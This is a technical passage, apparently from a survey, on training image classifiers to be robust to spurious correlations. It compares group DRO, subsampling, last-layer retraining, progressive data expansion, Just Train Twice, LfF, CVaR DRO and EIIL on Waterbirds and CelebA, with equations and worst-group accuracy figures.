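The distance $W_\infty$ is the infinite-order Wasserstein distance. Bounding it limits how far any part of the distribution may move, measured between the feature vectors that the network computes just before its final layer. Labels may not change. This distance allows inputs outside the training set, whereas many others would only allow the existing training examples to be reweighted. Smaller groups may move further. On Waterbirds, the permitted distance for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land.

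The training algorithm adds one step to group DRO. After drawing an example, it moves the feature vector a short way in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls it back if it exceeds the permitted distance. It then updates *q* and the model as before, using the loss on the altered features. This minimises an upper bound on the intended objective, because some altered feature vectors may not correspond to any possible image. For convex losses, the algorithm has the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ convergence rate as group DRO.

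To test the new method, Jo and colleagues changed the minority groups between training and testing. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, but all of those in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the ordinary dataset to 59.8% on this version, while the new method reached 72.1%. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. The new method reached 93.7% and group DRO 91.7%.

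Group DRO reached 90.6% on the original Waterbirds dataset, which is lower than its accuracy under the shift. Jo and colleagues attribute this to a known labelling mistake in the dataset, which counts three landbird species as waterbirds. After they corrected the labels, group DRO reached 94.1% without the shift, so the shift does lower its accuracy. More than a third of group DRO's worst-group error on the standard version of Waterbirds may therefore be due to wrong labels, which makes small differences between methods on this dataset hard to interpret.

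The extension makes little difference on the unmodified datasets. It scored 90.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.6% for group DRO, and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 89.3%. Its benefit depends on a shift within the minority group, and even with that shift it recovers less than half of the accuracy group DRO lost on CelebA.

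## Balanced subsets: subsampling, last-layer retraining and progressive data expansion

Group DRO keeps all the training examples and changes their weights. With group labels, we can instead train on a subset in which the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label. If every group contributes the same number of examples, half of the waterbirds in the subset are on water and half are on land, as are the landbirds. A rule that uses only the background is then right half of the time.

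### Subsampling

The simplest method cuts every group to the size of the smallest and trains on the resulting balanced subset. The smallest group in Waterbirds is the 56 images of waterbirds on land, so the subset has four groups of 56, or 224 images, and subsampling discards more than 95% of the training set. The smallest group in CelebA is the 1,387 images of blond men, so the subset has 5,548 of the 162,770 images.

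Discarding data has one advantage over upweighting. A large network can still memorise the few distinct exceptions when they are upweighted, but in a balanced subset half of the examples are exceptions, and a network that relied on the background would have to memorise all 112 of them. Balancing should therefore reduce the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described, as well as the statistical skew.

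Subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA in results from Idrissi and colleagues, cited in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports 86.9% and 86.1% for the same method. These figures are only a few points below group DRO's best. Discarding data has a larger effect on average accuracy, which on Waterbirds was 89.2% in the runs by Deng and colleagues, compared with 97.1% for ERM.

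A network could hardly learn to recognise birds from 224 images alone, but the networks in these experiments start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues compared networks trained with and without this pretraining on a balanced set of about 500 Waterbirds images. The network trained from scratch had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%, while the one that started from ImageNet weights reached 89.3%.

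### Refitting only the last layer

If most of a network needs a lot of data and only the final decision needs balanced data, the two can be trained separately. A ResNet50 turns an image *x* into 2,048 numbers, its features *z*(*x*), and a final linear layer combines these into class scores. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, first trains the whole network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels. It then discards the final layer, keeps the rest of the network fixed, and fits a new final layer on a group-balanced dataset *B*. With two classes coded as +1 and −1, this second step is a logistic regression:

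$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z(x_i) + b)}\right) + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. This matters because the features far outnumber the balanced images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it. The method fits the layer ten times on different random balanced subsets and averages the weights. Only λ needs tuning, and once the features are available, refitting the layer on 1.2 million images takes minutes on a single GPU.

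The balanced data can come from the training or validation set. In another variant, the team withheld the minority groups from the first step and used them only to fit the final layer.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| DFR, balanced training images | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| DFR, minority groups withheld from the first step | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| DFR, balanced validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% |

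When trained on validation images, DFR performs about as well as group DRO, which reached 91.4% and 88.9% in the 2019 experiments. The comparison is uneven because group DRO uses the validation set only for tuning, and the Waterbirds validation set gives DFR more than twice as many balanced images as the training set would. However, this version of DFR needs no group labels for the training set.

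### Why the last layer needs new examples

Surprisingly, withholding every blond man from the first step on CelebA raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the features. A network produces different features for images it has trained on than for new images from the same group, so a final layer fitted to the old images may not suit the new ones. Plots of the features on Waterbirds show this shift for the minority groups.

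Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, arrived at the same idea independently. They split the training set at random, train the network by ERM on one part, and fit the final layer on the other part with group DRO. Only the second part needs group labels. With 30% of the data reserved for the final layer, worst-group accuracy was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA. When they reused data the network had already seen, it was 75.2% and 69.2%. The 30% split of Waterbirds contains only about 17 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, yet fitting the final layer on this split worked better than reusing all 56.

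Reusing training images did much less harm on Waterbirds in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, where DFR still reached 90.2%. The difference may be due to Kirichenko and colleagues' use of an L1 penalty and repeated fits, since Nguyen and colleagues left most settings at their defaults.

Training only the last layer on a separate split also reduces group DRO's need for strong regularisation, because a single linear layer has little capacity to memorise. In one comparison on the same 30% of the data, group DRO reached 90.2% on Waterbirds when it trained only the last layer and 79.8% when it trained the whole network. Training the last layer on a subsampled set gave 81.1%. So few exceptions are left in the split that subsampling to match them discards too much data, and adjusting the group weights works better.

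### Do ERM features already contain the core feature?

DFR can only recombine features that the network already has. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), it assumes that ERM learns features well and independently of one another. If so, the earlier layers of an ERM network can recognise a waterbird on land, and the network fails on such images because its last layer gives the background too much weight.

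Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background. They then measured worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images and on the same images with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Training birds on a matching background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
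| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land, but it classified birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey, which reached 95.5%. Its class scores for a full image were also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which is expected if the network processes the two separately. Nguyen and colleagues also report that ERM produced better features for refitting than upweighting or group DRO did.

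But the ImageNet weights account for much of this on Waterbirds. Without them, DFR reached 53.9%. Fitting a last layer on ImageNet features that had not been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7%, so ERM on Waterbirds contributed only about 4 points to DFR's 92.9%. CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, supports the claim better. Starting from random weights, DFR still reached 85.0% there, compared with 39.8% for the ERM model.

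The claim also weakens when the correlation is perfect and the core feature is hard. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images whose upper half showed a 0 or a 1, the spurious attribute. The lower half showed something harder to classify, either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy. When they always agreed, refitting still worked for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks.

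A control experiment casts doubt on the clothing result too. Features from a network trained only on images of zeros and ones distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, about the same as features learned from the perfectly correlated images. Training on both halves clearly helped only for the digits, where accuracy was 99%, compared with 92% without it.

Retraining the last layer is also not enough to correct a network's reliance on texture. On images whose shape and texture point to different classes, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their original texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

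One possible reason is that networks sometimes discard key attributes in their later layers, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They instead fit the new classifier on features selected from all layers, and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. The balanced refit is therefore still useful, but it sometimes works better when it isn't limited to last-layer features.

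### How a small network comes to learn the background

Progressive data expansion (PDE) trains the whole network but controls the order in which the data arrive. Deng and colleagues based it on an analysis of how a small network learns. In their data model, each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and a spurious attribute *a* that equals *y* with probability α > 0.5. The input is a collection of patches in any order, like the regions of a photograph. One patch contains the core feature, one contains the spurious feature, and the rest are noise:

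$$x_{\text{core}} = \beta_c \, y \, v_c, \qquad x_{\text{spurious}} = \beta_s \, a \, v_s$$

The directions $v_c$ and $v_s$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the two features. The model is a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters $w_j$ to every patch, cubes the results and adds them up:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} \sum_{p} \left(w_j \cdot x^{(p)}\right)^3$$

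The sign of *f*(*x*) is the predicted label. A filter's overlap with a direction measures how well it has learned that feature. Let $c = w_j \cdot v_c$ and $s = w_j \cdot v_s$, both of which start close to zero. The core patch contributes $(\beta_c c)^3$ to the output in favour of the correct label, and the derivative of this with respect to *c* is $3\beta_c^3 c^2$, so a gradient step increases *c* in proportion to $\beta_c^3 c^2$. The spurious patch works the same way, except that the minority examples push *s* in the opposite direction from the majority. What remains is α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Deng and colleagues prove that early in training

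$$\Delta s \gtrsim \eta \, \beta_s^3 (2\alpha - 1) \, s^2, \qquad \Delta c \lesssim \eta \, \beta_c^3 \, c^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Because each overlap grows with its own square, a small lead soon becomes a very large one. The network learns the spurious feature first when

$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3 (2\alpha - 1)$$

This requires unequal groups and a spurious feature that is stronger than the core feature. In Waterbirds, α is 95%, so the factor 2α − 1 is 0.9, and the model learns the spurious feature over the core feature if the core feature is less than about 0.97 times as strong.

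Deng and colleagues use $\beta_c = 0.2$, $\beta_s = 1$ and α = 0.98 in their synthetic data, so the left side is 0.008 and the right side is 0.96. If both overlaps start at the same value and grow at these rates, the core overlap has increased by less than 1% by the time the spurious overlap starts growing rapidly. The network then predicts *a* instead of *y*, so it is right on 98% of examples and wrong on the entire minority. When the core feature is stronger, the network learns it quickly even if the groups are unequal.

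Deng and colleagues consider Waterbirds an example of the first case because the background is much easier to learn than the bird. Results from Kirichenko and colleagues complicate this. They reversed the task, making the background the target and the bird the spurious attribute. If the background were easier to learn, ERM should have had little trouble. But worst-group accuracy fell from 93.2% on balanced data to 77.4% at a 95% correlation, nearly as low as the 73.8% on the original task. Their network was pretrained, so its overlaps did not start near zero, which the theory assumes they do.

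### Why balanced data and momentum might help

On balanced data, α is 1/2 and the factor 2α − 1 vanishes. The gradient along $v_s$ shows how the cancellation comes about:

$$\nabla_{w_j} L \cdot v_s = -\frac{3\beta_s^3}{N} \left( \sum_{i \in \text{majority}} r_i \; - \sum_{i \in \text{minority}} r_i \right) s^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label for example *i*, and *N* is the number of examples. At the start of training, $r_i$ is about 1/2 for every example, so with equal numbers of majority and minority examples the two sums cancel and *s* does not grow. The proof covers only this early phase, but the formula suggests that any later growth in *s* would be corrected. If the network began to use the background, its errors would shift to the minority examples, the second sum would exceed the first, and the next updates would reduce *s*.

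Adding the remaining data brings the imbalance back. To keep the network on course, Deng and colleagues rely on momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones:

$$g_{t+1} = \gamma g_t + (1 - \gamma) \nabla L(W_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, g_{t+1}$$

After training on balanced data, *g* contains gradients for the core feature and almost none for the spurious one, so it should keep strengthening the core feature when new data arrive.

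This memory is short, however. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the synthetic experiments, any one gradient's share of the average falls below 1% after 22 steps. The growth rule offers an explanation that does not need momentum. After balanced training, *c* is large and *s* is still tiny. Since each grows in proportion to its own square, the spurious feature starts far behind and grows slowly.

### Warm-up and expansion

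PDE turns this analysis into a training schedule with two stages. On Waterbirds, it works as follows:

1. Draw as many images from each group as the smallest group contains, which gives a warm-up set of 224.
2. Train on the warm-up set for 140 passes.
3. Add 10 new images at random, spread as evenly over the groups as the remaining data allow.
4. Train on the enlarged set for 10 passes at a hundredth of the earlier learning rate, then go back to step 3.
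5. At the end, keep the version of the model that had the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

The warm-up set already contains every waterbird on land, so all new images come from the other three groups. On CelebA, the warm-up set has 5,548 images, and the model trains on it for 16 passes. Each expansion then adds 50 images and lasts 10 passes.

Deng and colleagues tested the parts of this schedule on 10,000 synthetic examples from their data model. In some runs they added all the remaining data at once after the warm-up, and in some they reset the momentum to zero at that point.

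| Training on synthetic data | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Warm-up, then all data at once, momentum reset | 67.7% | 98.9% |
| Warm-up, then all data at once | 74.2% | 99.0% |
| PDE, momentum reset | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| PDE | 93.0% | 93.0% |

Adding the data gradually accounts for most of the improvement, although it lowers overall accuracy by 6 points. Momentum adds 6.5 points when all the data are used at once, but only half a point in PDE. It seems to matter more on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy declined quickly after a reset.

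### Results on photographs

On real images, PDE had a higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO in the same team's experiments and a slightly lower average.

| Worst-group accuracy (average in brackets) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0% (97.1%) | 45.0% (94.8%) |
| Subsampling | 86.9% (89.2%) | 86.1% (91.3%) |
| Group DRO | 86.7% (93.2%) | 86.3% (92.9%) |
| PDE after warm-up | 86.0% (91.9%) | 87.8% (92.1%) |
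| PDE | 90.3% (92.4%) | 91.0% (92.0%) |

The size of PDE's lead over group DRO depends on the baseline. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, higher than PDE's result, and 88.9% on CelebA with a carefully tuned group DRO. Data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, also accounts for part of the lead. PDE used it on Waterbirds, but the group DRO baseline did not, because augmentation lowered its worst-group accuracy by a point. Without augmentation, PDE reached 88.9%, about 2 points above that baseline.

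PDE trained much faster than group DRO. On Waterbirds it reached its best validation result after the equivalent of 8.9 passes through the full training set, compared with 92 for group DRO, and on CelebA after 0.7, compared with 23.7. Group DRO was slow because it used a learning rate a thousand times smaller than PDE's warm-up rate. When Deng and colleagues gave it PDE's learning rate and weaker regularisation, it needed about 15 passes but reached only 77.3% on Waterbirds. They suggest that group-balanced batches repeat the small groups so often that a fast-learning network fits them before it has seen most of the majority-group examples.

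These counts also indicate that PDE used little of the remaining data. The Waterbirds warm-up takes 140 passes over 224 images, which equals 6.5 passes over the full set. If the 8.9 passes include the warm-up, the best model had gone through four or five expansions and seen about 50 extra images. By the same calculation, the best model on CelebA was, on average, halfway through the first expansion.

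Adding 50 images to 5,548 seems unlikely to explain the rise in worst-group accuracy from 87.8% to 91.0%. The lower learning rate after the warm-up is a more likely cause. The team found that lowering the rate was essential on Waterbirds, where keeping the original rate gave 85.4%, less than the warm-up alone. They report no run that lowers the rate without adding data, so it remains uncertain how much the expansion itself helps on photographs.

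### Limits and independent tests of PDE

The theorem covers two classes, a two-layer network and the early part of training. Deng and colleagues leave tasks with more classes and the analysis of transformers, the networks behind most text models, to future work. PDE also needs a group label for every training example, since both stages draw from the groups separately. The user has to choose the length of the warm-up and the number and size of the expansions, though moderate changes do little harm. On Waterbirds, adding 5 images at a time gave 89.9%, and adding 50 gave 88.1%.

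There is little independent evidence on PDE. Jo and colleagues include it in their comparison, but their figures for the unmodified Waterbirds and CelebA exactly match those of Deng and colleagues, so these figures are probably not from new runs. On a set of coloured digits that the PDE paper does not use, PDE reached 72.6% and group DRO 73.1%.

Jo and colleagues also ran PDE on their modified datasets, in which the smallest group changes between training and testing. On Waterbirds, where the species change, PDE reached 84.4%, compared with 89.2% for DFR and 91.7% for group DRO. On CelebA, PDE fell to 56.3%, DFR to 50.3% and group DRO to 59.8%. PDE's CelebA results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so its difference from group DRO means little. The gap on Waterbirds is clearer. PDE trains on the same 56 waterbirds on land at least 140 times, which may tie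 it more closely to their species.

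## Just Train Twice: upweighting a first model's errors

Group DRO and PDE need someone to record the background of every training photograph. Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, instead uses the examples a first model misclassifies as a rough list of the minority examples.

### The two stages

JTT starts by training an identification model $\hat{f}_{\text{id}}$ with ERM for *T* epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The training examples that this model misclassifies form the error set:

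$$E = \left\{ (x_i, y_i) \;:\; \hat{f}_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i \right\}$$

A second model then trains on all the data, with every example in the error set counting $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where $w_i$ is $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ if example *i* is in the error set and 1 if it is not.

In practice, the second stage runs ordinary ERM on a training set with $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of each example in *E* and one copy of every other example. Liu and colleagues chose *T* and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which gave *T* = 60 and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ = 100 on Waterbirds, and *T* = 1 and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ = 50 on CelebA. JTT therefore still needs group labels for the validation data, as do all the methods that *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*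 (2025) compares.

The first stage has to stop early because a fully trained ResNet50 classifies every Waterbirds training image correctly, which would leave the error set empty and make the second stage repeat ERM. Stopping too soon, however, makes the errors less informative. When Liu and colleagues varied *T* between 20 and 100 epochs, worst-group accuracy was high only between 40 and 60. Nguyen and colleagues criticise this sensitivity to overfitting and the extra settings that inferring groups can require.

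JTT trains its identification model on Waterbirds for 60 epochs, whereas Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one, but it uses a very low learning rate and a strong L2 penalty. The same penalty left an ERM model with a training accuracy of only 35.7% on the worst group, so it probably helps keep the exceptions misclassified.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how many minority examples an error set should contain. Let ρ be the share of examples whose spurious attribute matches the label, and suppose that the model's prediction follows the attribute except at a rate ε. The model then misclassifies a fraction ε of the majority and 1 − ε of the minority, so the minority's share of the errors is

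$$\Pr(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)(1 - \rho)}{\varepsilon \rho + (1 - \varepsilon)(1 - \rho)}$$

With Waterbirds' ρ of 0.95 and an ε of 0.02, this gives 72%, about 14 times the minority's share of the training set.

### What the Waterbirds error set contains

Liu and colleagues examined the errors using the training set's group labels, which JTT itself does not use. The error set includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, a recall of 87.5%. These images make up 19.1% of the error set (its precision), so it has about 257 images in total.

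The figures for the other groups follow from their enrichment, which is a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. Enrichment is 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land. The last three columns of the table are calculated from these rounded figures rather than taken from published counts.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | After upweighting by 100 | Share after upweighting |
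|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3 | 3,795 | 12.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 7,015 | 23.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 16.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 48.0% |

For waterbirds on land, for example, the 49 errors become 4,900 images and the other 7 stay as they are.

Upweighting removes most of the information the background gives about the type of bird. In the original training set, 85% of images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 2% of those with a land background. After upweighting, the figures are 67% and 56%. A rule that uses only the background would now be right on 61% of the images, which is worse than always answering "waterbird".

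The error set is nevertheless a poor list of minority examples. Only 118 of its 257 images, or 46%, belong to a minority group, compared with 72% in the calculation by Garg and colleagues. More than half are waterbirds on water, whose background predicts the correct label. The calculation assumes that the model relies on the background equally for both labels, but the identification model also seems to favour the more common label. It misclassified 88% of the waterbirds on land but only 38% of the landbirds on water.

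JTT therefore also corrects label imbalance. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training set, and Liu and colleagues suggest that their rarity is why so many of them appear among the errors. Upweighting the errors raises the waterbirds' share to 64%, making them the majority.

An experiment with true group labels indicates that this correction is useful. Liu and colleagues upweighted only the examples that break the correlation, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT on both. The reason may be that this upweighting leaves the classes imbalanced. In Waterbirds, multiplying the two minority groups by 19 would make the background uninformative, with about 3,500 landbirds and 1,060 waterbirds on each background, but waterbirds would still be only 23% of the images.

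On CelebA, the error set consists mainly of images with the rare label, blond. The published figures imply that the set contains about 14,000 images, of which 9% show blond men and 76% show blond women. Repeating each error 50 times raises the share of blond people in the training data from 15% to more than 70%.

It is less clear that JTT weakens the correlation with gender on CelebA. A model that relied on gender should misclassify non-blond women more often than non-blond men, but the published enrichment is 0.01 for the women and 0.32 for the men. Either the paper has swapped the two rows, or JTT's gain on this dataset comes mostly from correcting the label imbalance.

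### Changing the error set

Liu and colleagues also altered the Waterbirds error set before the second stage. Removing all the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The group proportions therefore matter much more than the particular images, and the error set works mainly as a substitute for group labels.

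The loss of 6 points fits the label-imbalance explanation, but the background may contribute too. If $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ stays at 100, removing the waterbirds on water from the error set leaves 1,057 of them in the training data and 7,015 landbirds on water, counting the upweighted copies. A water background then becomes evidence for a landbird, so the second model can learn the reverse of the original spurious correlation.

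In a related test, replacing the majority-group images in the error set with randomly chosen majority-group images significantly lowered worst-group accuracy. This need not contradict the result of the swap, because random selection also changes the proportion of waterbirds. Only 23% of the majority images show waterbirds, so the replacements would include about 32 of them instead of 136.

### Results on photographs

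JTT raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which used group labels for every training example, reached 91.4% and 88.9%, so JTT closed 75% and 81% of the gap. Ordinary upweighting with true group labels reached 88.0% and 83.3% in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. At least on these two datasets, upweighting errors instead of labeled groups lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

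With JTT, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. Group DRO's average is almost the same as JTT's on Waterbirds but about 5 points higher on CelebA. JTT heavily upweights blond people, which probably explains some of this difference, since 85% of the people in the training set are not blond.

### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) had already used one model's difficulties to train another. Its method, LfF, trains the two models at the same time and deliberately biases the first. It is based on two observations about coloured digits and corrupted photographs.

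A spurious attribute did harm only when it was easier to learn than the label. When 99% of the digits in each class had the same colour, a network trained to recognise the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. A network trained to recognise the colour was hardly affected by the same correlation. (Waterbirds shows no such clear asymmetry, as Kirichenko and colleagues found when they reversed the task.)

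Nam and colleagues also observed that the network learns a harmful attribute first. The loss on examples that fit the correlation quickly falls towards zero, while the loss on the exceptions rises at first and starts to fall only later. LfF strengthens this early tendency in the biased model by replacing the usual cross-entropy (CE) loss with generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \, \text{GCE} = p_y^{\,q} \; \nabla_\theta \, \text{CE}$$

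Here $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. The factor $p_y^{\,q}$ gives more influence to examples the model already gets right. With *q* = 0.5, the factor is 0.95 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and 0.32 when $p_y$ is 0.1. The model therefore improves further on the easy majority and largely ignores the exceptions. As *q* approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

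The other model trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}_B(x)}{\text{CE}_B(x) + \text{CE}_D(x)}$$

where $\text{CE}_B$ is the biased model's loss on the example and $\text{CE}_D$ is the loss of the model being debiased. Suppose that the second loss is 0.5. A waterbird on land, on which the biased model has a loss of 3.0, gets a weight of 0.86. A waterbird on water, with a biased loss of 0.05, gets 0.09. The biased model affects only these weights, whereas in product-of-experts debiasing its predictions enter the loss itself.

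LfF depends heavily on the deliberate bias. On the coloured digits it reached 74.0% accuracy, but when Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy dropped to 49.9%, no better than standard training. An ordinary model also learns part of the digit's shape, so its losses do not separate the exceptions as clearly. JTT avoids this problem by stopping its first model's training early.

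Nam and colleagues measured accuracy on hair colour in CelebA as an average over the four groups, with LfF reaching 84.2% and group DRO 85.4%. When Liu and colleagues tuned LfF for worst-group accuracy, it reached 77.2% on CelebA and 78.0% on Waterbirds, below JTT on both. They argue that interleaving the updates of two models tends to destabilise training.

### CVaR DRO and recomputed error sets

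CVaR DRO dispenses with the first model and upweights whatever is hardest for the current one. The name refers to the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1, \;\; 0 \leq q_i \leq \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

Because the weights are capped, the maximum is reached by spreading the weight evenly over the α*n* examples with the highest losses, not by putting it all on one example. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the average loss of these examples is at least as high as that of any group. Minimising it would then limit the loss of every group without anyone having to define the groups.

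This guarantee did not apply on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set and Liu and colleagues tried values of α between 0.1 and 0.5. The best value was 0.2, which makes CVaR DRO train on the hardest 959 images. Waterbirds on land would be less than 6% of these even if all 56 were included, and at some points in training only about 20% of the 56 were. On CelebA, α matched the share of blond men, but the hardest 1,387 images included only 13% of the blond men, while JTT's error set included nearly 95%. CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA.

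JTT's error set stays fixed even though the hardest examples change as the model learns. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues trained on Waterbirds and recomputed the error set at regular intervals from the second model's errors. They retuned the other settings for each interval.

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
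| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Updating the error set frequently did considerable harm, while updating it every 30 or 50 epochs worked as well as keeping it fixed. This is probably because the model learns the upweighted examples, which then leave the error set and drop from the full upweighting factor to a weight of 1. The model can then forget them before the next update. Group DRO changes its weights at every step without this problem, but it has only four weights and adjusts them gradually.

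### Mislabelled examples

The identification model's errors can also include images with wrong labels. JTT treats a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" the same way as a real exception to the correlation, and the second stage repeats it 100 times. Suppose that 10% of the labels in Waterbirds are flipped at random and the identification model uses only the background. It would misclassify 216 correctly labelled minority images and about 456 mislabelled majority images, so about two thirds of the error set would be mislabelled.

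In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Oh et al. (2022) found that on Waterbirds and CelebA, 10% label noise was enough to impair methods that select high-loss examples. They note that up to 40% of labels can be wrong in real image datasets annotated by people.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that a loss function designed to resist label noise does not solve the problem. A noise-resistant identification model correctly disagrees with the wrong labels, which puts the mislabeled examples into the error set.

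Oh and colleagues therefore select examples by the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model is unsure between the classes and does not depend on the recorded label. They proved that, for a simple linear model, mislabelled examples are more common among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole, but not among high-entropy ones. A neural network needs additional measures to keep it from memorising wrong labels or becoming overconfident. According to Stromberg and colleagues, the method does well when label noise is heavy but worse than other methods when there is little.

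Stromberg and colleagues first correct the labels by replacing each one with the majority vote of the example's nearest neighbours in a trained network's feature space. They then collect errors and retrain only the last layer. The correction relies on features that cluster by class. If a waterbird on land had mostly landbirds on land as neighbours, the vote would replace its correct label with a wrong one.

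With a small set of reliable group labels, a method can also learn which examples to ignore. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such a set to weight the remaining data. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the remaining data were wrong, and it gave almost all mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero.

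### Inferring groups from a reference model

JTT turns a first model's errors directly into weights for the training examples. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced EIIL, which instead infers groups from a first model and passes them to a method that expects group labels. EIIL was developed at about the same time as JTT.

EIIL divides the training data into two environments, chosen so that a fixed reference model behaves as differently as possible in them. It measures this by multiplying the model's class scores by a number *w* and checking how the loss in each environment changes as *w* moves away from 1. Each example *i* has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment *e*, and EIIL chooses these probabilities to maximise

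$$\left\| \nabla_{w} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} q_i(e) \; \ell\left(w \cdot f(x_i), y_i\right) \right\|_{w=1}$$

Larger scores make the model more confident, which lowers the loss where it is right and raises it where it is wrong. In a mixed environment these effects partly cancel, so separating the examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong gives a larger gradient. Creager and colleagues proved that if the reference model uses only the spurious attribute, the most extreme division puts the examples that fit the correlation in one environment and the exceptions in the other.

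Training group DRO on the inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with true groups. The inference worked better when the reference model had not finished training, and Creager and colleagues give much the same reason for this as the JTT paper gives for stopping early. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) later measured how unevenly EIIL distributes minority groups between the two environments and found a significant difference in most cases.

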